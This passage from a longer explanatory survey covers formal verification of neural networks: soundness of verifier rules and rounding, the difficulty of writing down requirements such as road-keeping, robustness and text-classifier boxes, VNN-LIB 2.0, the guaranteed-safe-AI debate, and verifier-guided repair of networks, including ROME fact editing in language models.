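A developer writes the verifier's rule for each operation in a small specialised language. ProveSound then uses an SMT solver to check whether the rule's limits could exclude a value that the operation can produce. One such rule is the upper line for a ReLU, y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l). For the first ReLU of the spike network, l is −300 and u is 700, so at z = 700 the line gives 700, which equals the ReLU's output. If the developer wrote z instead of z − l, the line would give 490 and exclude that output, so the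 rule would be unsound.

The rule has to work in every network, so Singh and colleagues use one symbolic network to represent all the places where it could apply. This lets ProveSound cover networks with any number of layers and millions of weights. General-purpose solvers that have difficulty verifying a large network directly can therefore still verify the rules of a specialised tool. But the proof covers only the rules as the developer wrote them in the specialised language. The verifier is usually a large program written in an ordinary programming language, and it may not implement those rules correctly.

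When the verifier VERAPAK cannot settle a region of inputs, it divides the region into smaller boxes and tries again. For instance, it might divide a 10 by 8 rectangle into sixteen boxes of 2.5 by 2. If it lost a box, it could declare the whole region safe without having checked all of it. Davis and colleagues modelled this part of VERAPAK in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that the boxes always cover the region and that the process eventually stops.

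The Dafny model uses exact numbers because floating point makes the proofs too slow and unreliable, but VERAPAK itself is written in Python and rounds its results. The published procedure calculates the upper edge of one box and the lower edge of the next separately, so rounding could leave a narrow gap between them. The team tests the Python code on generated inputs to look for differences from the model, but these tests can miss errors on inputs they don't include. The proof also assumes that the verifier VERAPAK calls on each box is sound.

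### Proofs that allow for rounding

Murray's certifier does account for rounding in the deployed network. It uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the network's output can change. Suppose the network's chosen class leads another class by a margin m, this margin can change at a rate of at most L, and the input can change by at most ε. In exact arithmetic, the chosen class stays ahead of the other if m > Lε. Murray subtracts two further terms:

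m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every other allowed input. If m = 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the certificate is valid as long as E₁ + E₂ is less than 0.5.

With the extra terms, the method can certify fewer inputs. Engineers can recover some of the loss by running the network at higher precision before deployment and using the measurements to tighten both terms. The table shows the share of test inputs certified for six networks that run in the 32-bit format.

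| Task | Exact arithmetic | With rounding | With rounding and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

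The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. The network that sorts characters into 62 classes has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but lost only about one percentage point, so network size does not explain the larger loss on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the difference to the inputs, whose overall size relative to the allowed change is about six times larger for CIFAR-10. The method takes a few milliseconds per input, and it rejected every false certificate from Murray's earlier experiments.

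The guarantee holds only if the deployed software rounds each operation in the standard way. Murray ran the networks in NumPy instead of the more widely used TensorFlow, which replaces some extremely small numbers with zero. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and it certified nothing in the 16-bit format.

Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout the project, including to write the proofs and the certifier. Rocq, an interactive theorem prover, checked every step of the proofs, so Murray had to check only the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems. The certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, and nobody has proved that it follows the theory. The evidence that it does is an audit of the new code and an exact match between the older part's results and those of a formally verified certifier on three networks.

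## Can the requirements that matter be written down?

Even a perfect verifier proves only the property it is given, and many important requirements, such as recognising a cat or avoiding harmful responses, have no formal definition. They are hard to define partly because they refer to things outside the network's input. A self-driving car has to notice every pedestrian, but its network receives only a grid of brightness values. Similarly, a chatbot's network receives only a sequence of tokens, though whether its advice is harmful depends on who is asking and what they do next. Sceptics conclude that researchers verify the properties that are easy to write down, and that these are seldom the ones that matter for safety.

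The objection is weakest when a network's inputs are physical measurements. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that a collision-avoidance network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The engineers who designed the system wrote this requirement, and a pilot could judge whether it is sensible. It translates directly into ranges for the network's five inputs and a condition on its outputs.

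### A requirement about a road

The car in a crosswind shows how a requirement about the world can become a property of a network. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues require the car to stay on a road that extends 3 units to either side of the centre. The property they verify, |output + 2x − y| < 1.25, doesn't include the road's width, but a short calculation connects it to the requirement.

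Let p be the car's position now and q its position one step ago. If neither the steering nor the wind changed, the car would move as far in the next step as it did in the last, and reach 2p − q. The network's output and the change in wind, w, both add to this:

next position = 2p − q + output + w

The network doesn't know p and q exactly. It receives the sensor readings x = p + e and y = q + d, where the errors e and d are at most 0.25 in either direction. The verified property means that the output equals y − 2x + r, for some r smaller than 1.25 in size. After substitution, p and q cancel:

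next position = r + w − 2e + d

The wind changes by at most 1, so the next position is less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3 units from the centre. The same argument applies to every later step. The limit of 1.25 is the road's half-width minus the allowances for the wind and the sensor.

A person had to find this argument, and it depends on assumptions about the world that no verifier can check. If the wind can change by 1.5 in one step, the same calculation gives a limit of 3.5, and the car may leave the road even though the network still has the property.

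### What local robustness leaves out

An image classifier has no comparable chain from the requirement to the pixels, so researchers usually verify local robustness instead. Cordeiro and colleagues write it as follows, where x̂ is the original image and ε and δ are small constants:

for all x, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

The formula compares the network's outputs with each other, not with the right answer. A network that gives the same output for every image satisfies it. More realistically, a network might mistake a pedestrian in a dark coat for a shadow and keep making that mistake however the pixels change within the limit. A verifier would then correctly prove that the network is robust on this image.

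Certified accuracy avoids this problem on test images, because it also checks the network's answer against a human label. But a second photograph of the same street, taken a moment later, usually differs from the first by more than the limit at many pixels, so the first proof doesn't cover it. An engineer could run the verifier again on the new photograph, but without a label the result would show only that the answer is stable.

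Ideally, a property would cover every image the network could receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues call this set the data manifold, and point out that in most cases nobody can define it mathematically. Researchers therefore approximate it with small regions around the examples in a data set. Each region contains infinitely many images, but the regions are still only a sample of the manifold, so they can miss realistic images, just as tests can.

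Local robustness is still the right property when the threat is an attacker who can make only small changes to a correctly classified image, because a proof of robustness rules out exactly that attack.

### The embedding gap

Even when people can state a requirement precisely, they state it in terms of metres, switches or sentences, while the network receives a list of numbers. A function called an embedding converts the former into the latter, and Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between them the embedding gap.

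The crosswind network has a simple embedding. It converts readings between −4 and 4 metres into numbers between 0 and 1, so a reading of x becomes (x + 4)/8. If a and b are the converted current and previous readings, the verifier has to prove that whenever both lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625,

2.75 < output + 16a − 8b < 5.25

This is the same property as before, but few readers would recognise it. If an engineer made a mistake converting it by hand, the verifier could correctly prove the wrong property. Daggitt and colleagues built a tool, also called Vehicle, to reduce this risk. The user writes the requirement in metres, along with the conversion, and the tool produces the version for the verifier.

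Other embeddings leave gaps between the meaningful inputs. Suppose a network receives the answer to a yes-or-no question as 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". A property can require the input to be exactly 0 or 1, but each such input makes verification much harder, and 20 of them produce about a million combinations. The usual solution is to allow every number from 0 to 1. A proof over this range also covers 0 and 1, but the verifier may find a counterexample at 0.97, which matches no possible answer, and so fail to prove a property that holds for every valid input.

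### Boxes around sentences

The gap is much wider for text. The contest benchmark for text classifiers, safeNLP, requires a network to recognise every point in a box as, for example, a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. Each point is a list of 30 numbers. Most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can convert a point back into words.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how much this matters. They drew boxes around sentences from two data sets and recorded the share of boxes for which the verifier ERAN could prove the property. They also generated new variants of the sentences by adding typos, changing words and, for the medical queries, paraphrasing. They then counted how many of these variants fell inside at least one box. The network had no special training for robustness.

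| Data set | Type of box | Boxes proved | New variants inside a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Within 0.005 of a sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Within 0.05 of a sentence | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Around variants with altered words | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical queries | Within 0.005 of a sentence | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical queries | Within 0.05 of a sentence | 5.00% | 28.49% |
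| Medical queries | Around paraphrases | 50.09% | 28.74% |

For medical queries, the smallest boxes had a success rate of nearly 98% but contained only 10 of the 11,209 new variants. Reporting only the success rate would make an almost useless guarantee look excellent, so Casadio and colleagues want researchers to report both figures.

Boxes built from variants of a sentence offer a better balance. A complete verifier, Marabou, raised the share proved to 11.69% for robot questions and 61.57% for medical queries. But the last column counts variants inside any box, even one the verifier could not prove. The test is also easy, since the new sentences are variants of the ones at the centre of the boxes, produced by similar methods. Users' own questions might fall inside the boxes less often.

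A box can also contain sentences that don't belong there. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?" It returned "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If this sentence lies inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

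Such errors are common enough to matter. Two people checked 50 of the language model's rephrasings of sentences from the robot data set. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other judged that 24% didn't. Across all 290 variants they checked, they agreed poorly about which labels were right. The agreement statistic tends to be low when most labels are the same, but the result still supports the sceptics, because a formula is unlikely to settle whether a sentence asks about being a robot if two careful readers can't agree.

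Casadio and colleagues respond with a weaker property, which requires only that the network not miss real questions about identity. They imagine the network as a filter that screens messages before they reach a chatbot. If the filter wrongly flags an ordinary question, the user gets an unnecessary disclosure, which is a nuisance, but if it misses an identity question, the company may break the law. Training the network on the boxes also led to fewer misses but more false alarms. On ordinary test sentences, the share of identity questions it caught rose from 91.3% to 98.6%, while the share of flagged sentences that really were identity questions fell from 95.7% to 85.0%.

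### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

Some requirements are easy to state mathematically but were impossible to write in the field's standard format. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input and one output, each of which could be a long list of numbers. Suppose a bank requires that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. To check this, a verifier must compare two runs of the same network:

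a ≤ b implies f(a) ≤ f(b)

With version 1.0, engineers had to merge two copies of the network into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the verifier then checked a different file from the one the company would run. The verifier also couldn't reuse results from one copy when analysing the other.

Version 2.0 lets a property refer to several networks, or to several runs of one network. Users can declare that two networks are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights, as happens after retraining. A property can also cover networks with several inputs, such as a photograph and its metadata, and can constrain values inside a network as well as its final output.

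The new version also addresses part of the rounding problem. Whoever writes a requirement states which type of number the network uses, such as 32-bit floating point. Anyone who wants a proof about exact arithmetic must declare the numbers as "real". This makes clear which claim the verifier is supposed to prove, though it doesn't make the verifier sound.

Sources disagree on whether version 2.0 allows more arithmetic than version 1.0. Ladner and colleagues say that version 1.0 lacked linear arithmetic constraints and that version 2.0 handles nonlinear operations. Roy and colleagues say that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. The sources may disagree because version 1.0 had no formal definition and verifiers accepted different variants of it.

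All 24 benchmarks in the contest's regular track came with a version 2.0 file, and four in the extended track came only in that format. One of those four contains 50 problems about whether collision-avoidance networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input rises. The new format let people write this requirement down. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 problems, so the networks don't meet it.

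VNN-LIB still cannot express some requirements. A verifier given a VNN-LIB file checks whether any input satisfies a list of constraints, so the file cannot express full invertibility, which requires a suitable input for every output in a set. Whoever writes the file must also still give limits for each pixel individually. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the one-line definition of robustness took a couple of thousand lines in version 1.0 for a single small image. More importantly, version 2.0 adds ways to compare two runs of a pedestrian detector, but it cannot be used to define a pedestrian because it describes only relations between numbers.

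### Partial requirements in aviation

Some systems fall between the collision-avoidance networks and the image classifiers. Their inputs are physical quantities, but there are too many for anyone to specify the right output in every case. Collins Aerospace contributed an example to the contest, a set of networks that take 400 to 800 sensor readings and estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Nobody has a formula for the true answer, but engineers can state some conditions that a reasonable estimate should meet.

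Collins proposed three kinds of property. Robustness limits how much the estimate may change when 2 to 16 of the readings vary by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity requires the estimate to move in the expected direction when readings shift. The third requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. A network could have all these properties and still give a poor estimate, but each counterexample identifies behaviour that an engineer had ruled out in advance.

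Collins wants such proofs because new aircraft products need approval from certification authorities. In its benchmark description, the company calls assessing a network's correctness and robustness a crucial step towards showing that the network has no unintended functions. It cites *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), a report it wrote with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. A joint technical report doesn't commit the regulator to accepting a proof as sufficient evidence. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from the same year, sets out how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It too addresses robustness, so complying with it wouldn't establish that a network's answers are right.

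### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove much broader requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and others, proposes that AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees of safety. Dalrymple's co-authors include Christian Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who helped build Reluplex. Each guarantee would rest on a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The crosswind proof is a very small example. Its world model consists of the rule for the car's movement and the limits on the wind and the sensor.

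Max Tegmark, another co-author, would avoid using large networks directly where possible. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), he and Steve Omohundro suggest that AI could help produce systems along with proofs that they meet human requirements. People would have to trust only a simple program that checks the proofs. AI might also extract the procedure a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues did this automatically for small networks, and produced working Python programs for 32 of 62 simple tasks.

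This approach removes the unreadable weights, and AI can already write some of the proofs, as Murray's work on rounding showed. Someone still has to say what the program should do, which takes a few lines for a sorting routine but is as hard as before for a pedestrian detector.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects mainly to the world model. He argues that a proof applies to symbols, and gives a strong guarantee about the physical world only if the symbols describe that world accurately. In his view, the most serious threats from AI involve systems that are too complex to model accurately and whose starting conditions nobody could measure in enough detail. He also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time to help.

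Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to predict what will happen, as long as it includes everything that could. The crosswind proof, for example, includes a limit on how fast the wind can change but no theory of weather. This answers the complaint about complexity well, but the limit has to come from measurement. If 10,000 hours of records contain no larger change, the 3/n rule shows at best that larger changes occur in fewer than 0.03% of hours. However rigorous the proof, a guarantee that relies on those records alone is far weaker than civil aviation requires. Engineers can add a monitor that detects when the wind changes faster than the limit, but the car then needs a safe way to respond.

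The two sides therefore disagree less about logic than about how often people can find a model that is simple enough to use in a proof and conservative enough to trust. Some good candidates exist for roads and aircraft, but few exist for human bodies and societies, and a specification such as "causes no harm" would have to cover both bodies and societies.

They also differ over the value of narrower proofs. For a machine that makes DNA to order, engineers could prove that the software rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens, because this only involves comparing text. To prove that the machine never makes anything dangerous, they would need a model of how any possible sequence could affect a living person. The first proof would block some attacks, but how much safer it would make people depends on how easily an attacker could design a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list,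 which the proof doesn't address.

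## Correcting a network after a failed check

Leofante and colleagues thought people were as unlikely to correct a network by hand as they were to check one by hand. But they noted that the 2010 robot-arm experiment had already used a verifier to guide repairs.

### How one change affects other inputs

A small network from *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) shows why hand edits are difficult. It has two inputs, x and y, and two ReLUs, p and q:

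p = max(0, x − 2y), q = max(0, 2x − y)

score for class 1 = p − q, score for class 2 = q − p

The input (3, 4) gives p = 0 and q = 2, so the scores are −2 and 2 and the network outputs class 2. If the right answer is class 1, an engineer could change the −2 in the formula for p to 0. Then p = 3, the scores become 1 and −1, and the network classifies this input correctly.

But every other input passes through the same weight. If x and y range from 0 to 10, a quarter of all inputs switch from class 2 to class 1, including (4, 5) and (9, 10). Another quarter, where the scores were tied at 0, become class 1. Even the smallest change to this weight that fixes the failed check, from −2 to just above −0.25, switches an eighth of the inputs from class 2 to class 1.

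Some of those switches may be improvements, since inputs close to (3, 4) could have the same error. A good repair should correct similar inputs and leave the rest unchanged, but the weights don't show which inputs belong to which group. In a deeper network, the change also turns ReLUs in later layers on or off, which makes its effects harder to predict.

### Retraining on the counterexamples

The usual remedy is to add the counterexamples to the training data with the right answers and retrain the network. Training reduces the average error, so it doesn't guarantee the right answer on any particular input, even the counterexamples. Retraining can also introduce errors on inputs the network previously got right.

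Pulina and Tacchella built retraining into their verifier. Whenever the solver found a spurious counterexample, an input that took the simplified network outside the permitted range but not the real one, the tool added that input and the real network's output to the training data. It then trained a new network and checked that. Retraining narrowed the range they could guarantee from ±0.575 metres to ±0.450 metres, still wider than the target of ±0.350 metres.

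Using correct answers from a simulator worked better. Adding one counterexample narrowed the range to 0.4 metres, and adding a second narrowed it to 0.355. Ten networks retrained with a random input instead of the first counterexample had best ranges between 0.47 and 0.6 metres. But retraining with a single added example sometimes left the tool unable to prove a range it had proved before.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) studied the general form of this loop in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. A verifier finds a counterexample, a repair step corrects all those found so far, and the two alternate until the verifier finds no more. If the loop ends, the verifier has proved that the network has the property. Boetius and colleagues showed that the loop always ends for some simple models, such as linear regression and a single ReLU, but can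 run forever on a ReLU network with an unbounded set of inputs. They couldn't settle the question for bounded sets, which are used in local robustness and the collision-avoidance properties.

### Finding the smallest change

A verifier normally keeps the weights fixed and searches over the inputs. Goldberger and colleagues did the reverse. They kept a list of faulty inputs fixed and searched for the smallest change to the weights that would correct them all, hoping that a small change would have few side effects. Their method works as follows:

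1. Choose one layer to change. The earlier layers stay the same, so for each faulty input the numbers that enter the chosen layer are constants.
2. Treat the changes to that layer's weights as the inputs of a new network, made up of the chosen layer and all later ones.
3. Ask a verifier whether changes no larger than δ can correct every faulty input.
4. Raise or lower δ and repeat, to find the smallest value that works.

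Changing two layers at once would make the constraints nonlinear, because the unknown weights would multiply each other. No ReLUs follow the last layer, so if only that layer changes, a single linear program can find the smallest δ.

The two-ReLU network shows that a small change to the weights can have a large effect. The published solution for (3, 4) changes two weights in the last layer by 1 each, the smallest amount that works. Both weights on q become 0, so the scores are now p and −p. The scores for (3, 4) tie at 0, which counts as a correction in the example. But class 2 can now never score higher than class 1. The input (3, 1), which the network had put in class 2 by 4 to −4, is now in class 1.

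Goldberger and colleagues found the same problem in a classifier of handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. They looked for the smallest change to its last layer that would alter its answers on chosen images. Altering one answer reduced accuracy to 87% on average, altering five reduced it to 59%, and altering 100 to 5%. In these tests, the team minimised the largest adjustment to any weight. When they minimised the sum of the adjustments instead, altering one answer left an average accuracy of 94%, but the worst case was 56%.

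They also tried to repair a collision-avoidance network that violated a safety property. They stopped the loop after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third modified network. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extended the method to several layers. Its tool, 3M-DNN, splits a network into smaller ones and looks for a minimal change to each.

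### Separating the pattern from the values

Each weight in a ReLU network affects both which ReLUs are on and what the network outputs once they are on. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, separated these effects by giving the network two copies of its weights. The first copy determines only which ReLUs are on, and the second uses that activation pattern to compute the output. The copies start out identical, so the network's behaviour doesn't change until a repair alters one layer of the second copy.

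For the input (3, 4), the first copy turns p off and q on. If the repair adds s and t to the two weights of q in the second copy, then

q = 3(2 + s) + 4(−1 + t) = 2 + 3s + 4t

Class 1 wins if q is negative, which is now possible because the first copy keeps the ReLU on. The repair must satisfy 3s + 4t < −2. Setting both s and t to −0.3 gives q = −0.1, and the scores become 0.1 and −0.1. Each additional input to correct adds linear inequalities, so a linear program can find the smallest repair or prove that no change to this layer will work. The guarantee covers only the listed inputs. In this example, the repair switches about 13% of the square from class 2 to class 1.

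The method can also correct infinitely many inputs at once. Because the first copy never changes, the regions where the network is linear stay in place. If class 1 must have the highest score along the whole line segment from (3, 4) to (3, 5), where the activation pattern is constant, constraints at the two ends are enough. When a line segment or flat surface crosses several regions, constraints are needed only at the corners of the piece in each region.

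Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the inputs the network got wrong. The table shows how much accuracy each method lost on inputs that were not part of the repair.

| Network | Weights and biases | Inputs to correct | Loss from provable repair | Loss from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, photographs | 727,626 | 752 images | 5.3 points | 13.4 to 15.4 points |
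| Handwritten digits | 88,010 | 100 lines from clear to foggy images | 2.4 or 5.9 points | 3.2 to 31.4 points |
| Collision avoidance | 13,350 | 10 flat slices of the input space | 0 points | 11.9 points |

Whether the repair succeeded depended on which layer was changed. For SqueezeNet, seven of the ten layers had a repair that corrected all 752 images, two provably had no such repair, and the attempt on the remaining layer ran out of time. The 5.3-point figure is for the best layer. In the collision-avoidance network, only the last layer could be repaired.

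Fine-tuning sometimes did better than provable repair on similar inputs. With well-chosen settings, it raised the digit classifier's accuracy on other foggy images from 19.5% to 79.5%, while provable repair reached 65.5% at best. With different settings and 50 lines, it ruined the network. It also made the collision-avoidance network worse on the inputs it was meant to correct, increasing its errors in the sample from 3 to 181.

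The collision-avoidance network still violated its safety property after the repair. The property covers a five-dimensional region, but the method could compute the network's linear regions only on two-dimensional slices of it. The proof therefore covers only the ten slices, and the repaired network still failed on 290 of 5,466 known counterexamples outside them.

### Repair methods in 2025 and 2026

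*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 repair methods on five image classifiers with 8 to 249 layers and measured how many errors each method corrected on new test images. A method corrected more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases, and in ten of those it had retrained or fine-tuned the whole network.

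Larger networks were harder to repair. A method called Apricot corrected over 70% of a small digit classifier's errors but only 2.6% of an 18-layer network's, and it reduced the largest network's accuracy by more than 10%. Another method, Editable Training, corrected about 36% of one network's errors but introduced new errors on about 12% of all test images, so the network's accuracy hardly changed.

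Methods that change single layers with the help of solvers or verifiers corrected 6% of errors on average, compared with 15% for methods that retrain the whole network. They also introduced fewer new errors, on 0.9% of test images compared with 1.9%. 3M-DNN ran out of memory on the largest network, and a similar tool, REASSURE, was compatible with only two of the five networks. These tools' guarantees cover the inputs used in the repair, not new images, so the low correction rates don't contradict them. The study didn't include Sotoudeh and Thakur's method.

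Recent work on provable repair has focused on narrower problems. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) use interval bounds to guide a network towards giving the same answer to people who differ only in a sensitive feature. They report that, on four standard data sets, the repair generalised to at most 95.93% of the full data and 93.16% of the entire input space.

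*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) repairs a neural safety certificate for a controlled system. It first leaves the controller alone and adjusts only the certificate's last layer, w, with a linear program:

minimise the sum of ξ, subject to Aw ≤ −b + ξ and ξ ≥ 0

A and b encode the conditions that the certificate must meet, and ξ measures how far it misses each one. The total size of the weights is also limited. The repair succeeds if and only if the smallest possible sum of the entries of ξ is 0. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) repairs the controllers themselves and reports the combined time for repair and verification in hours.

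Other repair methods are supported by measurements instead of proofs. In tests on a digit classifier and an 18-layer image classifier, *DeepProv* (2025) raised accuracy under attack by about 55% on average, often with little change in accuracy on ordinary inputs. The repairs worked best against the attack they targeted and only partly against others.

### Editing facts in language models

The best evidence that people can correct a large network comes from language models. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues presented ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a model such as GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. To locate a fact, they added noise to the words naming its subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", until the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring certain states in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's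 name, brought back the right answer.

ROME treats one table of weights in such a layer, W, as a store of facts. A list of numbers k represents the subject, and Wk is what the layer returns for it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the method uses gradients to find a result v that makes the model answer "Rome". It then computes new weights W′ such that W′k = v, while changing the results for other subjects as little as possible on average. For another subject k′, the result becomes

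W′k′ = Wk′ + r(v − Wk), where r = (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C describes how these lists of numbers vary in ordinary text. For the edited subject, r is 1, and for a subject with r = 0.1, the layer's result shifts by a tenth as much. The edit therefore also affects other inputs, as it did in the two-ReLU network, but the method keeps this effect small on average.

In Meng's tests, the edited models nearly always gave the new answer, and usually still gave it when the question was reworded. This counts against the 2018 judgement, although a person chose only the fact and a computer calculated the new weights. The edit guarantees only that one layer returns v for one exact k. The guarantee doesn't cover other facts, or rewordings, which can produce a different k.

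Later evaluations found side effects in all of these areas. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues showed that edited models often failed to update related facts, such as which country a relocated landmark is in. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that mentioning the edited fact in a prompt could change the answers to questions about other subjects. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that models edited many times in a row lost earlier edits and general abilities, gradually at first and then suddenly. They later traced some of the sudden failures to a flaw in ROME's code.

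It is also unclear whether the method locates facts. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers where tracing placed a fact poorly predicted which layers were best to edit. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that anyone understands how the model stores the fact.

### Why repair is harder than checking

Verification determines whether a network satisfies a property for all inputs, and repair determines whether any choice of weights would make it do so. Repair is at least as hard, because verification is the special case in which no weights may change. A proposed repair is also hard to confirm, unlike a counterexample, because the new network must be verified.

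*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* places repair at most one level above verification in the standard ranking of hard problems if the new weights must come from a finite list. If the weights can be any real numbers, the upper limit is a potentially harder class. The paper conjectures that repair is as hard as these limits allow, but doesn't prove it.

Correcting a network is difficult partly because the weights multiply values that depend on the inputs. When both are unknown, the constraints are no longer linear, so a mixed-integer solver can't handle them in the usual way. Goldberger and colleagues avoid this by fixing the inputs, and Sotoudeh and Thakur by also fixing the activation pattern. Many tools also search over real numbers and then round the weights to a format the computer can store, and the network may lose the property it had before rounding.

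Unlike retraining, a solver can guarantee the right answer on every listed input. It can also prove that no change to a given layer will work, so an engineer knows to stop looking there. When fine-tuning fails, the engineer can't tell whether a repair is impossible or the settings were wrong. Proofs about the old network no longer apply after either kind of repair, so the engineer has to verify the repaired network's other properties again.
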